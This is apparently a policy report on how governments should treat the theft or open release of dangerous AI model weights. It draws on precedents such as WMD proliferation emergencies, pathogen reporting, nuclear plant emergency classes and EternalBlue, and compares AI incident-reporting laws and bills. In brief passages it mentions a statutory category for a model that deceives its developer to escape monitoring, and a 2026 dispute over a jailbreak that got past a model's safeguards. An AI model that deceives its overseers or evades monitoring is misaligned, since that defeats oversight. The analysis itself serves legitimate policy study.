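Suppose an intruder steals a dangerous model from one company and another company publishes an identical one. If the theft is an emergency, there is a simple case for treating the release as one too. The worst that anyone can do with the weights is the same in both cases, and the published copy reaches far more people.

The opposite view is that a release has benefits and a theft has almost none. Researchers can study a published model, businesses can adapt it, and defenders can use it. A thief is also more likely than the average downloader to intend harm. Finally, a theft takes something the victim was trying to keep, whereas publishing a model is legal in most places.

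How a model's weights get out should affect what the government orders, but not whether it finds the model dangerous. After a theft, investigators may still find the only stolen copy, and a warning may reach defenders before the thief is ready. After an open release, there is no point in looking for copies, but officials know exactly what is out and can give the weights to every defender who needs them.

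Still, the rules on theft and publication have to be consistent, so a government that would accept the publication of a model should be slow to declare an emergency over its theft. If the law treats the theft as an emergency but lets the owner publish the same model, the company robbed on 10 May could end the case for an emergency by posting the weights on 3 June. Meta did something similar when it published Llama 2 six weeks after two senators had complained about the LLaMA leak.

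Theft by a hostile state is one exception, because part of the danger is that the thief has an ability its targets lack. Publishing the model would reduce that advantage but create a danger from everyone else who could then use it. Officials might reasonably regard the theft as serious even if they would have allowed the model's release, but an ordinary response to espionage may be enough.

There is also a more practical reason to treat release differently from theft. If both could lead to the same emergency orders, companies unsure where officials will draw the line might stop publishing models that are nowhere near dangerous. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes an incentive to publish. American laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable open models on a predictable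 schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would also give officials advance notice of releases.

### When the publisher is foreign

The research firm RedMonk found, in an analysis summarised by @IT, that almost all of the largest and most capable open models in 2026 came from China. In December, Raschka estimated that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If Congress had forbidden American companies to publish weights, the strongest open model in the world would still have been available for download.

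That weakens the case for restricting American releases, but only up to the level foreign models have reached. An American model well ahead of them in a dangerous skill would still add risk, and a restriction could delay that risk until a foreign company caught up. Under the baseline suggested earlier, an American publisher could defend its release by citing good evidence of a coming foreign release that no American rule would prevent, but not by citing future American releases.

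Kimi K3 shows how much notice a government might get. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, and concluded that the model was well below the frontier in hacking. If they had found it dangerous, the American government would have had no authority over the company. It could have warned defenders, asked the Chinese government to intervene and pressed American websites not to host the weights. None of these steps would have kept the weights from a determined attacker once Moonshot had published them.

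IEEPA's requirement of a foreign source should not be an obstacle here, but orders under the Act mainly bind people under US jurisdiction, who are not the ones to worry about. A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, like the one the White House hinted at in July, would have done little to stop an attacker from running GLM. But it could have stopped Hugging Face, which is based in New York, from using the same family of models to investigate its own break-in.

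## Older hazards in which loss of control counted as an emergency

American presidents have declared several emergencies because weapons, nuclear material or technology might spread, without waiting for anyone to use them. Staff at laboratories and nuclear plants must also raise an alarm when containment fails, even if nobody has fallen ill. These measures are much older than large AI models, so they give some evidence of how a proliferation trigger might work. The evidence is limited because copying a file, unlike stealing a drum of uranium, leaves nothing missing.

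### Three emergencies about spread

On 14 November 1994 President Clinton found that the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and of the means of delivering them, was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). His Executive Order 12938, published in the Federal Register as *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), mentions no attack or victims. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the danger was real, but the finding is about who might acquire such weapons.

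The order relied on IEEPA and the Arms Export Control Act. It required the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports that would help a foreign country acquire these weapons and to bar Americans from work that could contribute to their spread. Foreigners who knowingly and materially helped a chemical or biological weapons programme could no longer sell to the US government or send their products to the United States.

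Countries faced up to eight sanctions, from the end of most aid to the loss of landing rights for state airlines. Although the emergency was about the spread of weapons, Clinton reserved near-automatic sanctions for their use. The sanctions applied to any country that illegally used chemical or biological weapons, unless the Secretary of State made an exception. If a country had only acquired such weapons or prepared to use them, the Secretary could choose whether to impose sanctions. A rule about model weights could be graded the same way, with mild measures after a theft and severe ones after an attack.

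Clinton renewed the emergency a year later in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Weapons of Mass Destruction* (White House, 1995). President Trump's notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Proliferation of Weapons* (Federal Register, 2025), extended it into its thirty-second year. The emergency is older if one counts the 1990 order on chemical and biological weapons that Clinton's order replaced.

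President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13222 in August 2001 because the Export Administration Act of 1979 was expiring, not because of a new danger. In the order, published by the White House as *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (2001), he identified a threat in foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, and in certain foreign boycotts, given the Act's expiry. He used IEEPA to keep the existing export rules and licences in force. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, it was the sixth emergency order with the same title since 1983.

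The White House told Congress that the country needed a new statute and that the President looked forward to signing one soon. A year later, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of Emergency Regarding Export Control Regulations* (2002), Bush renewed the emergency because Congress had not acted. Congress passed a permanent export law in 2018 but did not repeal a few of the old act's sanctions provisions. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) cites those provisions as the reason for renewal, and the House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) records another renewal in August 2026.

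The White House's *Executive Order 13617* (2012) contains the finding closest to a worry about stolen weights. President Obama declared an emergency over the risk of nuclear proliferation from the large stock of weapons-usable material in Russia. Unusually, he used his emergency power to protect Russia's money. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia was diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its warheads, and the United States was buying the result as reactor fuel. The White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Blocking Property* explains that people with legal claims against Russia might seize the payments in American courts, which could have suspended the arrangement. Obama therefore froze the payments so that creditors could not seize them, but still allowed the money to reach Russia.

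*Witness the Death of a “Sanctions” Program*, a post on the law blog SanctionLaw about the end of these rules, remarked that the meaning of "national emergency" was clearly open to broad interpretation. That was true, but the measure was narrow and directly addressed a problem that could have stopped the uranium from being made safe.

Clinton had made the same finding in the White House's *Executive Order 13159* (2000). The Brennan Center lists that emergency as expired under the Act's anniversary rule. Obama declared its replacement four days after the twelfth anniversary, renewed the new emergency twice, and ended it in 2015. By then, Russia had converted all 500 tonnes and received all its payments, according to the White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Termination of Emergency*.

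### What decades of renewals suggest

These orders are good evidence that an American president can treat spread as an emergency before anyone is hurt. Presidents of both parties have done so for more than thirty years. If a foreign intelligence service stole a dangerous model, the White House could reuse much of the wording of Clinton's order.

They are weaker precedents for the proliferation trigger, because none responded to a particular loss. Each finding describes a continuing condition, so nobody had to prove that anything had escaped on a certain day. In Russia's case, the aim was to deal with the uranium while its owner still held it. These presidents acted while a loss could still be prevented, which is also when the economists' argument for caution is strongest. A president who followed their example closely would declare an emergency over poorly guarded weights without waiting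 for a theft.

The renewals also show how such an emergency can become permanent. The Korea Times' *US extends national emergency declaration over N. Korean threats for another year* (2026) describes another emergency, which dates from 2008 and is based partly on the risk that fissile material will spread from the Korean Peninsula. The US last renewed it in June 2026 on the grounds that the threat continues, much as it does in the notices about weapons of mass destruction. That may well be true, but a threat of this kind will exist every year. We also can't judge whether an emergency worked by how long it lasted. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, twelve years after Clinton's order, though export controls may have slowed other countries.

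Obama could end the uranium emergency because its task could be measured and completed. An emergency over stolen weights has no natural end, since nobody can confirm that every copy is gone. Drafters could set an end point by tying the order to work that can be finished, such as repairing the hospitals' networks or rebuilding the developer's security. They could also end any search for copies once an equivalent open model appears.

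An emergency can also become a long-term substitute for legislation, as the export-control emergency did for seventeen years. Renewing it each August was much easier than getting a bill through Congress. If Congress fails to pass an AI law, an emergency declared over one stolen model could end up as the main American law on AI. A president who used an emergency to write new rules for AI companies would have a weaker claim to Congress's consent than Bush, who was preserving rules that Congress had once authorised.

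### Missing pathogens

For dangerous pathogens, American law relies on a duty to report, which applies without a presidential declaration. The government keeps a list of "select agents and toxins", including the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and the poison ricin. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell law enforcement and one of the two federal agencies that run the select agent programme. In practice, "immediately" means within 24 hours, and a written report is due within seven days.

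The laboratory has to report a theft or loss even if it has recovered the agent or identified the person responsible. This makes sense for anything that can be copied, because a thief who returns a vial may have kept a drop and grown more from it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* also covers releases, including a worker's exposure or an escape beyond the primary barriers of the containment area, even if nobody is ill.

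Reporting a loss doesn't start an emergency, but it alerts officials who already have powers to act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2014) provides for registration, security checks on people with access, record-keeping, inspections and the suspension of a laboratory's registration. An inventory also lets a laboratory notice that something is missing. A law on model weights that copied only the duty to report would leave out most of the measures that make a report useful.

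Two incidents show the limits of such a duty. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, and five people died. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, although a National Academies panel thought the scientific evidence alone could not establish their origin. Nobody had reported a theft. The present rules, which came later, would not have helped, because the duty to report begins only when somebody discovers the loss.

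In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents went to Lubbock, and Butler soon signed a statement, which he later disowned, that he had destroyed the vials by accident. The authorities had investigated the possible theft intensively without declaring a national emergency. A government could handle an unconfirmed loss of model weights in the same way.

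### Failing barriers at a nuclear plant

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted four emergency classes for nuclear plants. Much of the system depends on three barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Operators judge whether each barrier is intact, potentially lost or lost.

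| Class | Usual test based on the barriers |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | None need have failed, but the plant may have become less safe |
| Alert | Loss or potential loss of the fuel tubes or the cooling system |
| Site area emergency | Loss or potential loss of any two barriers |
| General emergency | Loss of two barriers, and loss or potential loss of the third |

None of these tests requires a radiation injury. A general emergency also follows if attackers take physical control of the plant. The plant's own staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that conditions have crossed a threshold, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. In a general emergency, they also immediately recommend whether people nearby should shelter or leave.

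At Three Mile Island, under an earlier version of the system, staff declared a general emergency at 7:24 a.m., about three and a half hours after the accident began. Roughly half the reactor core melted, but the containment building held, and most later studies found no clear effect on nearby residents' health. Few people call the declaration a false alarm, because barriers had failed. A government that acted on a proven theft of model weights could defend its decision on the same grounds if no attack followed.

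These classes start a plan that the plant and the local authorities have already rehearsed, but they give nobody extraordinary legal powers. The rehearsed plan may be a more useful precedent than such powers. A developer could define its own barriers, such as the edge of its network, the machines that hold the weights and the limits on data leaving the building. An intruder inside the network might then trigger an alert, and one who had reached the weights might trigger a more serious class. This would help in deciding when an attempted theft justifies action.

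The spread of model weights is harder to measure reliably than a nuclear accident. A plant's instruments measure temperature, pressure and radiation, and usually nobody is trying to falsify the readings, whereas an intruder may edit a developer's logs. Unlike copied weights, a reactor also stays in one place, so officials know in advance whom to warn and which roads to use.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

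The closest digital case is EternalBlue, an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) held by the US National Security Agency (NSA). It used a flaw in how Windows computers share files to let an intruder run programs on another machine without a password, and then attack the next machine from there. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue along with other NSA tools and began advertising the collection in August 2016. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools.

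Microsoft released a fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning that its EternalBlue exploit had been stolen. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download. On 12 May, 28 days later, somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

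So anyone with a supported version of Windows had 59 days to install a free fix, and most of those who did were safe from this method of attack. How much an urgent campaign could have achieved in the second interval depends on how fast people were already installing the fix. If, to use invented figures, half of the remaining vulnerable computers received it every 30 days, about 26 per cent would still have been vulnerable on 12 May. A campaign that cut the 30 days to 10 after 14 April would have reduced that share to about 7 per cent.

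Britain's National Health Service shows why so many computers were still vulnerable. The National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog, found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. The health service's digital agency had told them in March and again in April to install the fix, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Hospitals may put off updates because they need to test them first, and some equipment, such as scanners, depends on software that only the manufacturer can change.

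Other organisations still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting for the general public in 2014. Microsoft had a fix for customers who paid for extended support, but made it free to everyone only after WannaCry struck. Not releasing it sooner was probably the clearest missed opportunity of the 28 days, since the fix already existed and the exploit was public.

The sequence fits the three triggers fairly well. The NSA knew for years what EternalBlue could do and kept it secret, so nobody acted on the capability alone. The theft led to a private warning and a fix, but no declared emergency. The free fix for Windows XP came only after the attack. The private warning did more good than anything governments did later, and it worked because the NSA could tell one company exactly what to repair. Publication on 14 April was a second chance to act, and an order to install the fix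 might have helped. Even after the attack, some owners didn't install it. On 27 June, another attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue to reach their computers, although it could also reach others with stolen passwords.

WannaCry's spread ended quickly, partly through luck. Its code checked for a particular web address, and when Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered that address on the first day, most new infections shut themselves down.

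### Where the comparison with weights fails

| Hazard | Copying | How people notice a loss | Chance of recovery | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-usable uranium | Not possible; more requires enrichment | Inventory and radiation detectors | Real | Guard it, buy it or dilute it |
| Export-controlled technology | Easy for files and know-how, hard for machines | Often they don't | Poor for files and know-how | Licences and sanctions |
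| Pathogens | A skilled person can grow more | Records, though small samples can escape notice | Possible but uncertain | Drugs, vaccines and quarantine |
| Reactor barriers | Does not apply | Instruments, often within minutes | Staff may restore cooling | Shelter or evacuation |
| EternalBlue | Immediate and almost free | Publication or intelligence | None after publication | One fix, if people install it |
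| Model weights | Hours for a large model | Logs, a posted copy or intelligence | Small for a private copy, none after publication | Many separate repairs |

Even uranium is harder to track than the table implies. The White House's figures work out to 25 kilograms per warhead. If Russia had measured its 500 tonnes to within one part in a thousand, half a tonne could have gone missing undetected, enough for 20 warheads. But whoever took it would still have had to move heavy, radioactive material, and could not have made more by copying it.

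EternalBlue resembles model weights much more closely in how it spread, but the remedy was far simpler. The exploit depended on one flaw, so one fix protected a computer from every copy. A model that can attack hospital networks may find a different flaw in each network and keep finding new flaws after the hospitals fix the old ones. No single company can fix them all. However, EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, while someone with a large model's weights may have to rent processors from companies that a government can find and restrict.

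Danger was also easier to establish in the older cases. Officials already knew that anthrax can kill and that highly enriched uranium can be used in weapons, so once they learned that the material was missing, they knew that the loss mattered. With a model, they also need a finding that it has dangerous capabilities. And there are far more legitimate reasons to publish a capable model than to distribute samples of plague.

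A list modeled on the select agent list could be a partial answer. A government could add a model as soon as tests showed a dangerous capability, while the developer still had the only copies. After a theft, officials would then only have to check whether the model was on the list. They would need to revise it much more often than a list of pathogens, because test results would go out of date and open models would catch up.

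## Laws and bills that count weight theft with or without injury

California's AI law doesn't require a company that loses the weights of a dangerous model to report the loss until somebody is hurt. By contrast, an American laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax must report it even if nobody falls ill. Lawmakers elsewhere have drafted definitions that don't require injury, and some of these would cover attempted theft. The injury requirement matters for a proliferation trigger because a government can't act on a theft that the company may lawfully keep secret.

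### California

California's legislature first tried a definition based on risk. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general about the theft, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how people used them. His veto message did not discuss the incident definition.

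Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. One is unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Another is loss of control of a model, with a similar condition, and a third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislature therefore accepted increased risk as a reason to report deception, but not weight theft.

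SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only once it has injured somebody, so, read literally, the law doesn't require the 24-hour warning before then, even if the stolen model is dangerous.

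SB 53 addresses the security of weights in other ways. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed its security was strong just after a theft might break the law, though it would be free to say nothing.

### New York

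New York's RAISE Act began with a definition close to SB 1047's. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) covers theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape, if the event gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but it need not have happened yet for the event to count. That version gives the developer 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

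Under the evidence condition, a company would have had to report the theft of a model able to attack hospital networks, and might not have had to report the theft of a model with no dangerous capability. But a company that had never tested its model properly could have claimed to have no evidence.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto this version of the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a compromise that used much of California's wording. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, lists the same four incidents as SB 53 and includes its injury condition for stolen weights. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

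The amended RAISE Act keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline makes little difference for stolen weights because it too applies only after an injury. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other agencies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and that enforcement starts in January 2027.

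Less obvious changes also narrowed the duty. The 2025 text covered unauthorised use of a model, such as the Discord group's reported use of Mythos, if the use showed increased risk. It also covered some models that developers had distilled from frontier models, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distilled models are usually smaller and cheaper to run, which would make them attractive to a thief without a data centre. The amended text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

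### Two federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Its clause on weights uses California's wording but omits the injury condition. A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to report it to law enforcement within 24 hours. Because a theft would count as an incident even without injury, the 24-hour deadline could apply before anyone was hurt.

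The bill has no test of danger for stolen weights either. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which the trillion-weight model in the introduction would just cross, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. A company would have to report it if an engineer opened the weights of a harmless model of that size without permission, but not if a thief took a more dangerous model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations.

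The LLaMA leak, the best-known leak of a language model, would not be reportable under SB 53, the FRONTIER Act or either version of the RAISE Act. Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that is about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Excluding it may be right, but the exclusion depends on the model's size rather than on anything testers found.

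Representative Nathaniel Moran's June 2026 bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have the Secretary of Commerce choose which models to cover, using capability thresholds or other measures. Their developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights, theft, and attempted theft with a "credible prospect" of success. They would also have to report near misses, meaning events that would probably have caused serious danger if luck or a third party had not prevented it.

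The bill's normal deadline for reports is seven days, which is too long if the government hopes to stop an intruder who needs only hours. The Secretary would have to require faster reports when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill does not set the exact deadline for them. Developers would have to report what they knew about the suspected attacker, the method and the implications for national security. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act specifies little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves other details to later regulations. Officials considering emergency action would need to know at least what the model could do and whether the thief had a complete copy.

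Moran's bill also requires developers to report certain dangerous capabilities. In the imagined case, the company would have had to tell the Secretary by 22 March, 49 days before the theft, that its model could attack hospital networks. Officials would therefore have known about this danger when they learned of the theft.

None of these federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Saxena counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The AI Kill Switch Act, also still in committee, has its own reporting duty with a 15-day deadline. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill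 that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

As introduced, the federal bill would also stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would leave more protective state laws in force. Under either version, the federal duty would probably override California's injury condition, since that condition makes the state's duty weaker than the federal one. Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, SB 315, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions as background to the federal effort.

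### The European code and Ortega's proposal

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by harms such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, published in July 2025, is more explicit about weights. Companies that sign the code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, and a death within ten. This is nearly the reverse of California's priorities, and it makes sense if reports are meant to prevent the next harm.

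In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that each developer's own safety claims determine what it must report. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, and support this with an experiment in which amateurs did no better with the model than without it. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident, and the agency would coordinate containment if necessary.

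Ortega does not discuss stolen weights at length, but under the definition, the effect of a theft would depend on how the company had argued that its model was safe. If the company had relied on filters to block dangerous requests, a theft would immediately invalidate its argument, since the thief would have the model without the filters. If the company had instead shown that the model lacked the dangerous ability even after hostile fine-tuning, the argument would still hold. The rule would therefore identify the thefts that matter without a separate list of dangerous models.

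Ortega defends the proposal by comparing it with reporting rules in other industries. In 2024 an American nuclear plant reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. Airlines must report certain fires and engine failures even when the plane lands safely. He prefers his definition to the OECD's, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, because staff on a night shift may not know what is plausible. The same objection applies to New York's "demonstrable evidence" standard, but not to the FRONTIER Act, under which staff need only establish that someone accessed the weights.

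The comparison shows that a government can run such a system, but it is weaker evidence that this one would work. Regulators know which parts of a reactor matter, whereas each AI company would write its own claims. Ortega admits that this rewards companies for claiming as little as possible, and he suggests letting the agency review each case and insist on broad claims. He leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. His regime also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would miss the theft of an unreleased model, which may be the most valuable kind to steal.

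### Three ways to lose the weights

The imagined company illustrates these differences. Suppose its model is large enough to fall under every definition, and a state secretly steals the weights. The company finds traces of the theft on 2 June, and nobody is hurt until the hospital attack on 20 September. The table gives the reporting deadline under each law or bill, along with the results for a leak posted online by a research partner and for a lawful open release.

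| Text and status | Deadline and recipient | Silent theft, found on 2 June | Public leak | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | 72 hours, attorney general | 5 June, if risk rises | Yes, if risk rises | No |
| California SB 53, in force | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | 5 October or later | Only after an injury | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text, replaced | 72 hours, attorney general and homeland security division | 5 June, with evidence of higher risk | Yes, with the same evidence | No |
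| RAISE Act, 2026 text, enforced from 2027 | 72 hours, Department of Financial Services | 23 September or later | Only after an injury | No |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | 72 hours, Department of Commerce | 5 June | Probably | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, bill | 7 days, Department of Commerce | 9 June | Yes | No, but some capabilities are reportable |
| EU code, voluntary | 5 days, AI Office | 7 June | Probably | No |
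| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours, a government agency | 3 June, if a claim is weaker | Yes, on the same condition | Left open |

The October date is optimistic because California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, which here means discovering that the theft led to deaths. The hospitals and the company may never connect the attack to the stolen model, so the duty to report might never begin. If the company had missed the traces in June, none of the other definitions would have produced a report before the attack either.

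The wording leaves some doubt about whether the leak counts. The research partner had permission to hold the weights, but posting them probably counts as exfiltration, and the strangers who download them have no permission. An accident at the developer is harder to classify. If an employee published the weights by mistake, much as Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, the phrase "inadvertent release" in the 2025 RAISE Act would clearly apply. The FRONTIER Act has no such phrase, and a company's lawyers could argue that nobody had broken in. These American texts also place the duty on the developer, not on the partner that lost the copy and may be the first to know.

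An open release is not an incident under any of the laws or bills, because the owner authorised it. SB 53 does count making a frontier model available for copying as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act is similar, and gives the release of weights as an example of a change to an existing model that can require a new report. But both allow the developer to publish the report at the same time as the model, which would leave officials no time to object before the release.

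### The case for waiting for an injury

SB 53's findings give no reason for the injury condition. One finding calls timely reporting essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", a phrase that fits a theft better than a death. Another describes incident reports as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, and someone monitoring those effects might naturally count injuries. New York seems to have adopted the condition as part of the bargain to match California, which is a reason to have the same rule but doesn't justify the rule itself.

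There is still a reasonable case for requiring an injury. An injury is a clear event, whereas "unauthorized access" could include every employee whose permissions were out of date, and a small office could receive more such reports than it can handle. A state emergency agency can organise ambulances and evacuations, but it can't recover weights from a foreign intelligence service, so it might be able to do little with an early report. Reports are also sensitive, because a spy who saw a government file of recent thefts would learn which intrusions the victims had noticed. The company may already be working with the FBI, which might want as few people as possible to know.

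The point about what a state agency can do is the strongest, but it supports sending the report to a federal agency rather than waiting for a death. California already lets its officials forward reports to the federal government and exempts the reports from public records requests. A risk condition like the one in SB 1047 would remove most of the trivial reports. There should be few real thefts anyway, unless national governments are stealing far more weights than anyone has admitted. In that case, the federal government would have more reason to want the reports.

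An injury condition also suits theft particularly badly, because it depends on the one fact that a robbed company is least able to learn.

### Reporting more than a government would act on

A broad duty to report is much easier to justify than a broad power to declare emergencies, because a mistaken report costs so little. In the earlier example of the anonymous posting, a response that cost 10 and brought a benefit of 40 was worthwhile only if the weights were at least 25 per cent likely to be out. Let d be the probability that they are out and the model is dangerous, and suppose that a report and a quick investigation together cost 0.3 (another invented figure) and reveal the truth. The government then spends the 10 only when it should, and gains 30 each time. The report is worth having if

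30d > 0.3,

or d above 1 per cent. Between 1 and 25 per cent, the government should want to hear about the loss but should not declare an emergency on the strength of the report alone. Even above 25 per cent it would usually be better to investigate first, as long as the investigation took hours rather than weeks.

Drafters of a proliferation trigger should therefore avoid adopting a reporting definition unchanged. Under California's definition, the emergency would begin only after an injury, which would make the rule a harm trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act's, an engineer's unauthorised look at a harmless model could set it off. Anthropic's draft federal bill sets separate thresholds for reporting and emergency action. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, but the department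 could halt a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic would be subject to such orders, so it has an interest in a high bar, but one can accept separate thresholds and still argue for a lower bar for emergency action.

Early reports can also make emergency action more careful. The legal research group LawAI criticised a federal intervention against an AI company in which officials, apparently caught by surprise, relied on legally doubtful powers and gave the company no due process. Officials who learn of a theft within three days have more time to choose an appropriate measure.

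Companies might still hesitate to report if they expected a report to lead to an emergency order. Moran's bill tries to reassure them by barring any government from using the information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. But the bill lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and an order suspending the model could well fall under that exception. The bill therefore protects companies better from punishment than from interruption of their business. Penalties of up to $2 million a day may matter more to a company that has already found the theft, though they also give companies a reason not to look too hard for one.

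Reports would also help fill the gap in the public record of thefts. California is due to publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028. Under the injury condition, a summary could list no stolen weights even if thefts had occurred, as long as no developer had connected one to an injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar summary for Congress by January 2028 that included thefts in which nobody was hurt.

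## What a government can order after weights have spread

Once the imagined company has reported the theft of its weights, officials have far more power over the company than over the thief under the laws in force in late 2026. The American government's most drastic action against an AI model that year cut off access within hours. That order worked because the developer still controlled every known copy of the weights, and nobody had reported a loss.

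### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, shortly after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. The government did not publish it, so the public knows its terms mainly through Anthropic, which objected to them.

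The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both sides' accounts, which differ mostly on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Its statement does not mention a refusal, but Lau and colleagues also report one. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* had reviewed the findings and thought the testers were asking what ordinary defenders would ask. The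 government had released no evidence of its own, which makes its account hard to assess.

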